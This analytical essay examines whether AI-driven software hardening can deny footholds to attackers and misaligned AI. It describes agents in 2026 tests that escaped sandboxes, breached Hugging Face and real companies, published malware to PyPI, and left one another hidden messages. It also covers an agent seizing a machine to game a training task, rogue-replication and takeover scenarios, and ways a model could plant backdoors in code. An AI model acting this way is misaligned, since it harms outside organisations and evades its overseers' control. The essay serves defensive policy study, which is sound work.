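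Countries that depend heavily on software should therefore gain more from hardening than they lose in intelligence, especially as rediscovery becomes more common. The agencies that lose their tools may disagree. Police have a stronger objection than intelligence agencies, since they can't replace a phone exploit with a planted employee. Some security researchers have defended police hacking because the alternative might be a law forcing companies to build in a secret way to read messages. If hardening made phones nearly impossible to break into, governments might push harder for such a law, which would create a weakness on every phone.

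Governments also have less choice than they used to about which flaws stay secret. Between May and November 2026, Anthropic reported an average of 21 flaws a day to open-source maintainers, without officials choosing which to withhold. That is more in two days than the US government disclosed in a year. But a government can still limit who gets the best tools for finding flaws. In June 2026, according to the Atlantic Council, US export controls led Anthropic to disable customers' access to Claude Fable 5 soon after releasing it. Such restrictions might keep a powerful tool from a rival's hackers, but they can also keep it from maintainers, who live all over the world.

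## Would hardened software deny footholds and computing power to misaligned AI?

A state can bribe an employee or plant one, but an AI system acting without its developer's permission would find that harder, at least at first. Unlike a human intruder, it also needs computers powerful enough to run it.

### What the system would need

An AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called its weights. To keep running outside its developer's control, it would need a copy of that file, suitable chips, money to pay for them, and enough time before somebody noticed. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly divides the problem into getting resources, copying the weights out, starting up on new machines, and staying there.

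A foothold on an ordinary machine doesn't give a misaligned AI the chips it needs to run. If its weights were a trillion numbers of one byte each, they would take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which eight AI chips with 128 gigabytes of memory each could hold. Hijacked home routers can't replace those chips, though they could help the AI hide its traffic, as they did for Volt Typhoon.

A system can also do harm without leaving its developer's computers. It can send commands from there to machines elsewhere, as AI agents did in 2026.

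If it did need chips of its own, it could get them in several ways:

| Route to chips | Main obstacle | What hardened software changes |
|---|---|---|
| Break into a data centre through a flaw | Finding a flaw that works | Closes most of this route |
| Use somebody's stolen cloud password | Login checks, and an owner who notices the bill | Very little |
| Rent chips with earned or stolen money | Identity and payment checks | Little, unless the money comes from hacking |
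| Misuse chips that the developer lets it use | Permissions and monitoring | Almost nothing |

Renting computing power is cheap on a small scale. If a chip costs $3 an hour, running eight continuously costs about $210,000 a year. A misaligned AI might earn that through online work or steal it through fraud, and neither requires a software flaw.

Denying computing power to a misaligned AI is a smaller job than denying it every foothold, because large numbers of AI chips sit in data centres run by companies with big engineering teams, which can patch quickly. Hardening lacks this advantage against spies, who can operate from a few neglected routers.

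### How close are AI systems to managing this?

In 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, described a "rogue replication" threat model in which AI systems escape their developer's control, make money, buy or rent chips, and run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to this. It estimated that such systems would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took over 5 percent of the business done by email scammers who impersonate a company's contacts. To get chips, they might use shell companies to pass identity checks, or buy gaming chips. They could also hide their copies in many places so that the authorities couldn't find them all.

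At $210,000 per copy, $200 million a year would keep about 950 copies running. But the estimate assumes that a system gets the 5 percent, which it would have to compete with experienced criminals for. It also assumes that the weights have already left the developer's network. Hardening could help most by making it harder to copy them out, but that wouldn't help if the developer has published them.

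UK AISI has tested many of the skills involved. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, which include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent. They were best at getting money and computing time, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access.

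This pattern weakens the case for hardening, because the models did best at the stages that depend least on software flaws. But the tests were easier than real conditions. UK AISI ran them in a closed environment and used imitations of payment and cloud services where it could. It also tested the skills separately, while a real system would have to use them in sequence without anyone noticing.

Suppose a system must complete four stages and succeeds at each 60 percent of the time. It would complete all four only 13 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent if it succeeded at each stage 90 percent of the time. But twenty independent attempts with a 13 percent chance each have a 94 percent chance of producing at least one success, so a lot depends on whether an early failure alerts anybody.

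UK AISI judged that the models it had tested would probably fail to replicate in real conditions, and it had seen none try without being told to. Those models date from October 2025 or earlier. Later ones are much better at breaking into computers, so the judgement about ability is probably out of date. The 2026 incidents provide newer evidence.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can write working exploits. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents, copies of a model that can use tools and work through a task by themselves, had no direct internet access. They could get software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own network.

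The incident report OpenAI published in August describes how the agents got out. On 26 June they used a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. OpenAI discovered this after Artifactory stopped working on 4 July. The company blocked the paths it knew about, told JFrog on 6 July, and restarted the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory again.

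Hugging Face is a website where people share AI models and data. The agents inferred that it might hold answers to their test. One of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and left them where other agents could read them. Agents then used flaws in how the site processed datasets to run commands on 41 of its servers. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines, collecting more credentials along the way.

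Other agents attacked OpenAI's own research network. On 19 July some of them took control of a machine there through an n-day, a published Linux flaw that OpenAI had not yet patched on that machine. In a separate run, agents found a signing key that earlier agents had left where others could read it, and used it to make themselves administrators of Artifactory again.

This is strong evidence that software flaws can matter for containing AI systems, and it shows that a single patch may achieve little. Between late June and mid-July, the agents exploited at least three previously unknown flaws in Artifactory alone, and fixing the first contained them only briefly. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from that research environment and initially blocked all outgoing connections. This was safer than waiting to find the next flaw because it put the whole program out of the agents' reach.

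### Anthropic's models and three organisations

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Each model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that provided the test environment.

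In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious component in PyPI, a public collection of Python software. The component was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company whose scanner automatically installed new components to check them for malware. The model obtained credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems. It had reasoned early on that publishing the component would be wrong if the internet were real, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

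A third, unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself after concluding that the target was real.

The scan shows why it is hard to discourage AI attackers by making easy targets rarer. If hardening had removed nine out of ten easy targets, a model might have had to scan 90,000 machines to find one. That would deter a person working by hand but make little difference to a program. However, the larger scan would give network owners ten times as many chances to notice it.

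### Which openings would hardening have closed?

The two companies' reports make it possible to sort the main openings by kind:

| What the agents gained | What let them in |
|---|---|
| Internet access from OpenAI's tests | Software flaws |
| Use of Hugging Face accounts | Credentials exposed in public |
| Commands on Hugging Face's servers | Software flaws |
| Wider control at Hugging Face | Mainly credentials found along the way |
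| A relay hosted at the cloud company Modal | A customer's application that required no login |
| Control of a machine on OpenAI's research network | A published Linux flaw |
| Internet access from Anthropic's tests | A configuration error |
| Data from Opus 4.7's target | Basic weaknesses in the company's systems |
| Access to the security company | A scanner that trusted new components, then stolen credentials |
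| Access to the third model's target | Credentials on an exposed page, and a flaw that let in database commands |

None of these openings came from deceiving a person. Better software would probably have stopped the July break-in at Hugging Face near the beginning, since the agents needed a flaw in Artifactory to get out and more flaws to take over servers. It would have made less difference in Anthropic's cases. The models already had access to the internet, and Anthropic says they relied on basic methods such as guessing weak passwords and using pages that required no login.

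AI tools could find some of these weaknesses too. A scanner that reads a company's own website code should detect a flaw that lets attackers inject database commands. But that code belongs to the company, so a program that repairs shared open-source components would not cover it. Somebody has to run the scanner on each company's code and settings.

The cases also show how long agents can go unnoticed. OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised internet access through Artifactory by 26 May, and OpenAI began to contain them eight weeks later, on 20 July. A team at OpenAI had seen some of this activity around the time it began. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April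 and came to light only on 24 July. The two organisations Anthropic was able to reach had noticed nothing. By comparison, the typical break-in that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days.

Money was a harder obstacle. Mythos 5 needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and the email provider required a phone number. The model tried several ways to get money for one, but all of them failed. It then got around the requirement by finding an email provider that didn't ask for a phone number.

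### What the agents were after

None of these agents appears to have been seeking independence. OpenAI's agents were trying to get test answers. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in messages they left one another. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic says none of its models pursued a goal of its own or copied itself out.

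The cases therefore provide evidence about what AI systems can do, but very little about how often they would try to escape. They also don't show that the agents could have kept a copy of themselves running on stolen chips. OpenAI's agents took credentials, data and code from Hugging Face.

A hard task and enough time can lead an AI system to break into other people's computers, even if it has no wish for freedom. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind its main model had rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took full control of the machine and changed the time there, and the training process counted this as a success. Such behaviour became more common as training went on. A future system whose task needs more computing power might try to get chips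 in a similar way.

Safeguards on the AI itself can also reduce the risk. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. But these safeguards work by changing the agent's behaviour, so they may not help against a system whose aims are more deeply wrong.

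### Will defenses improve before a takeover is possible?

The agents of July 2026 were roughly as good as skilled human hackers, though faster and more numerous. People disagree much more about whether hardened software could withstand AI far more capable than humans. One such debate is about *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI gains control of the leading AI projects and kills almost everyone in 2030.

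*My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik Buterin, 2025) argues that the AI 2027 scenario gives one side superhuman AI and leaves everyone else's defenses roughly unchanged. Buterin accepts that an attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws. But he expects developers to find the flaws before release if good bug-finders and proof tools are widely available. He expects some mistakes to remain because human intentions are complicated, and he expects companies to still ship careless code where security doesn't matter. He thinks neither problem applies to the systems that keep people alive.

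His best argument starts from the scenario's own assumption of a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI, thinking thousands of times faster than people. If all of them together couldn't write software without serious flaws, he says, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario describes. His other evidence, a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, is less convincing because he got the figures from an AI research tool and they assume the best security techniques available.

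Kokotajlo's main answer is that the defenders won't have such an AI on their side. In the scenario, the leading company wrongly believes it has made its AI safe. Its rivals have merged with it, gone out of business, or raced just as hard and ended up with misaligned AIs too. He thinks even a trustworthy AI would probably lose if it were six months behind, because the stronger AI could think of an attack the weaker one had missed. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the lead, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that.

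If defenders have to rely on the second-best AI, a six-month lead gives the best one a long time to exploit flaws. Suppose the leading AI finds a flaw today that its rival will find in 180 days, and organizations then take Verizon's median of 43 days to install the fix. The leading AI could use the flaw for more than seven months. The gap disappears if defenders get the leading AI first, as Anthropic tried to arrange with Project Glasswing, but then the defense depends on that AI doing the work honestly. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski points out that misaligned AIs could fail to develop the defenses that would stop them, or produce poor ones.

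Tom Davidson, another researcher, is less pessimistic about this. He says a company could ask human experts to list promising defenses and become suspicious if its AI left out a good one. He also thinks a takeover would require years of building factories and other equipment, so a defender who was six months behind would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo doubts that employees who already trust their AI would agree on what counts as suspicious.

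Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree mainly over how likely it is that one actor will gain a large lead. Buterin concedes that defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, and says his case becomes stronger the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive. Kokotajlo agrees that more time would help. Buterin also sets a lower standard for success, since an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

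Kokotajlo's example of France shows the limit of that standard. Even if no AI could hack France's electricity grid, he writes, France would still have to defeat the robot army of an AI that controlled American and Chinese industry. Hardened software could keep an AI from stealing control of those industries, but it wouldn't help once people had willingly handed over the factories.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a different doubt in 2022. He questioned whether even well-behaved AI could protect the world from out-of-control AI, partly because the people in charge of a well-behaved system will make it obey the law and respect other people's property, while an out-of-control system can lie, steal and sabotage. The FBI's experience with old routers supports him, since the bureau needed a court's permission to clean hijacked ones and had to leave the flaws in place.

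Hardening has less of this problem than most defenses, because it doesn't require finding the attacker or breaking into anything. Browsers already update themselves with their users' consent. But Byrnes's objection still applies to machines whose owners do nothing, and no improvement in AI bug-finding will resolve it.

### Can a cleverer attacker beat a better defense?

An attacker needs only one weak point, and *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post from July 2025, is about whether defensive AI can overcome that advantage. This is harder when the attacking AI is much more intelligent than the defenders' AI. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that the defenders' AI can find and 20 that only a much stronger AI would recognise. Fixing all 1,000 would keep out every criminal who uses similar tools, but the stronger AI would still have 20 ways in, and nothing in the defenders'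 results would reveal them.

If this is right, finding and fixing flaws works against every kind of attacker only when the attackers are roughly equal in ability. It could stop criminals, many states and an escaped copy of an ordinary model, but do little against a far more capable model. Mozilla's view that there is no deeper layer of flaws would be very reassuring if true, but nobody can test it until the stronger AI exists.

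Formal proof is the best defense against a superintelligent attacker, because a correct theorem about a program holds no matter how capable the attacker is. The attacker would have to look for a false assumption that the proof relies on.

In the same discussion, Thane Ruthenis suggests that a superintelligent AI could write proofs that exploit mistakes in the proof checker or in people's understanding of the result. Using several independent checkers makes it much harder to exploit mistakes in a checker. Human misunderstanding is a more serious problem, because people still have to read the specification. Both are dangers mainly when the untrusted AI writes the proof. A core that people verified before such an AI existed, and have not changed since, gives it fewer opportunities.

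This suggests that developers should first use small, verified cores to protect the machines that hold AI chips and model weights, because those machines are the most valuable to a very capable AI. Ordinary bug-finding can protect most other software from most other attackers.

### When the AI is already inside

Hardening software doesn't help much if the AI system already has permission to do the harmful thing. OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential for Artifactory so that they could fetch packages. The agents used it to leave messages for one another, and at first they didn't need to exploit a flaw because the permissions OpenAI had set allowed it.

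A misaligned AI could also get computing power without breaking into anything or paying anyone. If a developer lets an AI system write code, start experiments and decide how much computing power each one gets, the system could run an extra copy of itself inside a large experiment. METR examined the danger of these "rogue deployments" inside AI companies in a 2026 report. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that a system might have a simple motive, because training rewards AI for convincing people that it has solved a problem. METR found that agents often tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

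Hardening still helps when an AI system has some permissions and tries to get more. If an agent is allowed to use eight chips, secure software can stop it from taking 8,000. The agents that took control of a machine on OpenAI's research network through the Linux flaw had exceeded their permissions, and an earlier patch would have blocked that route. But an AI with authority to use 8,000 chips doesn't need to exploit a flaw to get them. Its developer has to limit that authority, require a person's approval for large jobs, and keep records that the AI can't change, and someone has to act on the alarms.

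## Could the hardening program itself create a shared weakness?

A hardening program gives AI systems the authority to read other people's code, list its flaws and write patches that run on millions of machines. If most of the world relied on the same few models and companies, one theft, blind spot or bad update could hurt everyone at once. That would be a common-mode failure, like the one on Ariane 5, where two identical navigation units failed from the same software error.

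### A list worth stealing

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had nearly 33,000 candidate findings that it had not reported to maintainers. Many are probably minor and some are false, but an attacker who stole the list could skip most of the search for vulnerabilities.

Other collections are just as large. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July. Those flaws are spread over many companies, so no single theft would expose them all. Athena, Chainguard's pool, is more concentrated. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 42 percent of the first 40,000 flaws in Athena were rated high or critical in severity. A thief could also learn about flaws from the repaired components that Athena's members get early.

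Hackers have already stolen a list like this. In August 2025, F5, which makes equipment that manages and protects traffic to large websites, discovered that state hackers had been inside its network for a long time. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reports that they took some of its source code and details of flaws it was still fixing. F5 told the public in October and urged customers to install its updates. It knew of no attacks using the undisclosed flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *F5 Reveals Nation State Breach and Urges Immediate Patching*. Intruders with that access might also have altered F5's products, but independent reviews found no sign of it, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

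Anthropic keeps information that thieves could use out of its public ledger. For a flaw that it hasn't yet reported, the ledger shows only a date and a hash, a fingerprint computed from the text of the finding. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text. Someone could confirm a guess at the exact text by hashing it, but a detailed finding is far too long to guess. Once the maintainers have the report, Anthropic adds a status and severity. It names the project and the kind of flaw only when the disclosure window closes.

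The hashes exist mainly to hold Anthropic accountable. When it publishes a finding, anyone can compute the hash and confirm that the text matches the original entry. Outsiders can also spot delays. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity counted ten undisclosed findings that were already past the 90-day window.

But a hash doesn't protect the original text, which Anthropic has to keep somewhere. Anthropic's explanation of the ledger covers what the public can see, but not how the company stores the originals. Six outside firms also handle some of them. In May 2026 Anthropic began letting Glasswing partners share their findings with regulators and industry bodies, according to Quartz (2026). This gets warnings to more people who need them, but it also creates more copies that attackers could steal.

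Secret lists may be losing their value anyway. In an April 2026 discussion among open-source security engineers, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that people should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public, because someone else can ask a model the same question. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, replied that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws while the flaws were still secret. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) estimates that Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, receives more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security bugs.

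That still leaves about two-thirds that only one person has reported, so a thief could learn a lot from a stolen list. The best protection is to keep the list short. Anthropic could do this by scanning open-source projects no faster than it can check and report the results, but attackers would then have more time to find the same flaws first. Paying for more people to check and fix the flaws would shorten the list without that drawback.

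### Do different models miss the same flaws?

Suppose two AI models each miss 20 percent of the flaws in a program. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 4 percent. But if they miss the same flaws, using both still misses 20 percent.

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) report the most direct test in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* They used 24 combinations of a model and the software around it to scan a real program whose flaws were not yet public, running each combination twice. The 48 scans found 265 confirmed security flaws in total. The best combination found 160 of them, so a company that used only that combination would have missed 105. Thirty-eight of the flaws turned up with only one model. This suggests that different models complement one another, but the 265 can't include flaws that every model missed. Galea Curmi and Wilde's full collection contains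 65 more confirmed defects, perhaps including some ordinary bugs, that none of the 48 scans found.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found much less variety. Five models reviewed 150 code samples. All five found something in 55 samples, and none found anything in 19. The study concludes that the models mostly detect the same bugs, so a second model mainly adds false alarms.

The two results can both be right if models agree on familiar flaws and find unusual ones partly by luck. Tal, Kloos and colleagues repeated identical scans five times. Of the 158 model findings that matched one from an ordinary static analysis tool, 134 came up in all five scans. Of the 161 other findings, only 22 came up in all five, and 80 came up just once. Some of those 80 may be false alarms, but the pattern suggests repeating a scan is worthwhile even with the same model.

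Changing how the models search also helps. PentesterLab (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 45 agents looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects and used a forum to share what they learned. They found many flaws that agents working separately had missed, and the two groups' findings overlapped surprisingly little.

Variety can't always make up for a weaker model, though. The security company Semgrep gave five other models code containing two flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, and none found either flaw without very revealing hints (*Needles and haystacks*, 2026).

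Models may also become more alike as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and on judging job applicants. In one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. None of these tasks involved code, so the results are only a reason to suspect that models also make similar mistakes about software flaws.

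Models also tend to make the same mistakes when they write code. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical programming tasks and found only three vulnerabilities that were unique to one model. If models make a certain kind of mistake and also miss it when they check code, it could end up in thousands of unrelated programs. Each program would then need its own repair, whereas Log4Shell could be fixed in one component.

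Scanning with AI is still worthwhile, because a program that one model has checked has fewer flaws than before. The danger is that people will drop other methods because an AI scan found nothing. Fuzzing doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so it should catch some flaws that models overlook. Projects should keep using it and sometimes switch to a model from a different developer.

### Can anyone trust code that an AI wrote?

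So far the models' mistakes have been honest ones. A model could also leave weaknesses on purpose, because somebody tampered with it or because it is misaligned. Programmers have worried about a similar problem with compilers since 1984, when Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave a lecture called "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He explained how someone could add a secret password to a login program without leaving a trace in its source code:

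1. Change the compiler so that it adds the secret password whenever it compiles the login program.
2. Change it again so that whenever it compiles a new compiler, it adds both changes to that one too.
3. Compile the altered compiler, then delete both changes from the source code.

Anyone who reads the source code of the login program or the compiler will now find nothing wrong. But the compiled compiler still contains the trick and passes it on to every new version.

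In the 2000s, the computer scientist David Wheeler developed a way to detect Thompson's trick using a second, unrelated compiler. The second compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code, which produces a new compiler that should behave as the source code specifies. The new compiler and the suspect one then each compile that source code, and the two results should be identical, bit for bit. If the suspect contains the trick, it will add it to its result and the two won't match. An attacker could pass the test only by planting the same trick in the second compiler. The test doesn't show that the source code itself is harmless, so somebody still has to read it.

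An AI model can't be checked this way, because it has no readable source code from which to build a clean copy. It could also introduce a weakness more simply, by leaving out a length check, which would look like an ordinary mistake. HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, warns that a poisoned model could supply malicious "fixes" to widely used software.

People can check the code without trusting the model that wrote it. The aim, as with Wheeler's second compiler, is to use checks that an attacker would have to defeat separately.

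A different AI model can review the code, preferably one from another developer. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer from the same model family as the writer is likely to share its blind spots. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. In tests, AI models have sometimes gotten deliberately flawed work past a reviewer, so a second model makes tampering harder but can't rule it out.

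Human reviewers' mistakes are probably less like the model's, but people have too little time to study everything that AI writes, and they missed the backdoor Jia Tan hid in xz. They will do better if the changes are small. A patch for the picture program's caption length should not change the login code, and a reviewer can quickly notice if it does.

Reproducible builds protect a later stage. Several people compile the same source code separately and check that they all get exactly the same program. If the official download differs from theirs, somebody may have altered it after the programmers finished. But this doesn't help if the weakness is in the source code. Wheeler's test is also still needed, because people who all use the same infected compiler will get the same infected program.

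Formal proof is the strongest of these checks, but a dishonest model could still hide a weakness that the specification doesn't cover, or help write a specification that leaves something out.

Having a model write the specification twice, in different formal languages, should expose some of those gaps. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested this on two sets of programming problems. On the first set, when both specifications were wrong, they had the same error 25 percent of the time if they were in the same language and 22 percent if they were in different languages. On the second set, the rate fell from 10 to 6 percent. The improvement was modest and the errors were unintentional, so people should still read the specifications for important code.

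### One bad update

On 19 July 2024, a single faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. The file was a routine update to help CrowdStrike's program recognise new attacks, and no attacker was involved in the crash.

The update made the program look for 21 pieces of information when it had only 20. The program read past the end of the list, and because it ran inside the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. A memory-safe language would have prevented the bad read, but a program that halts inside the core of an operating system can still crash the machine. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, many computers were crashing before they could download the fix, and staff had to repair them by hand.

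Hardening will mean many more updates, and so more chances for one to cause a serious crash. If each of 1,000 updates has a 0.1 percent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one serious crash is about 63 percent.

The usual remedy is staged release, in which a company sends an update to a few machines first and continues only if they keep working. CrowdStrike's customers could already delay new versions of its program, but that setting didn't cover this kind of file. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 percent of the machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It has since introduced staged release for these files.

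Staged release is slower, and attackers can study a security patch as soon as the first machines have it. Bagnall argues that AI has made it more important for everyone to patch at the same time, at least against unskilled attackers. He also doubts that every project should follow the same process, since some systems take months of planning to upgrade while others update themselves.

The delay can be short, however. Suppose a company updates 1 percent of its machines immediately, another 9 percent after two hours and the rest after eight. The average machine waits about seven hours, whereas organisations usually take weeks to install a patch everywhere. This schedule would catch crashes but miss problems that take days to appear. That limitation is reasonable for an urgent security fix, and routine updates can move more slowly.

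### Who gets the strongest models?

The hardening program also depends on a few companies deciding who may use their best models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026 and added about 150 more in June, in more than 15 countries. In October it replaced this arrangement with three levels of access, which Help Net Security describes:

| Level | What it allows | Who can get it |
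|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Security teams, maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws |
| Red Team Access | Also simulated attacks on systems the user may test | Organisations only, after a review that can take weeks |
| Specialized Access | Also testing power grids, flight systems and the like | A small group, reviewed together with the US government |

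The access level makes a large difference. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage hacking challenges, five times each. Without special access, its safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

OpenAI started with wider access. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams after verifying their identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In August it introduced two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and a less restricted model for approved defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained that the leading models refused legitimate work.

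The case for restricting access is that it gives defenders a head start. Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox into 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model produced two. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in that test, but criminals could have used the same ability on unpatched flaws. Anthropic said in April that over 99 percent of the flaws the model had found had no patch yet. But the head start is short, since Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The head start only helps if people install the fixes in that time.

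Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) objects that a private company is deciding which infrastructure gets defended first, and that people who had no say will suffer if the company misses something. It also expects models to be weakest on software unlike their training data, such as the software used in medical devices, factory controllers and regional banks. An attacker who knows one of those fields well could make up for that weakness, but the specialists who might defend it were not among the first 50 organisations.

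Relying on one supplier is itself a risk. Red Hot Cyber reports that on 12 June Anthropic suddenly suspended Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for all Glasswing partners. The suspension followed the US export-control order, so one government decision took the same tools from hundreds of defenders at once. Organisations that depend on one company's model should have another ready.

Restrictions make more sense for building exploits than for finding flaws. All 24 combinations in Galea Curmi and Wilde's test used models outside the restricted Mythos family, and some cheap ones did very well. GPT-5.6 Luna found more confirmed flaws per scan than Claude Opus 5, at 11 cents per flaw instead of $1.34. Attackers can use such models too, so denying small defenders good bug-finding models would protect very little. Anthropic already lets ordinary customers search their own source code for flaws and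 patch known ones.

Prices have fallen as well. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), and *Claude Mythos 5.2*, from Anthropic, lists the newer model at $8. But a small hospital with no security staff gains little from cheaper access, because nobody there could use the model or check its results. It depends on its suppliers to scan their products and deliver fixes.
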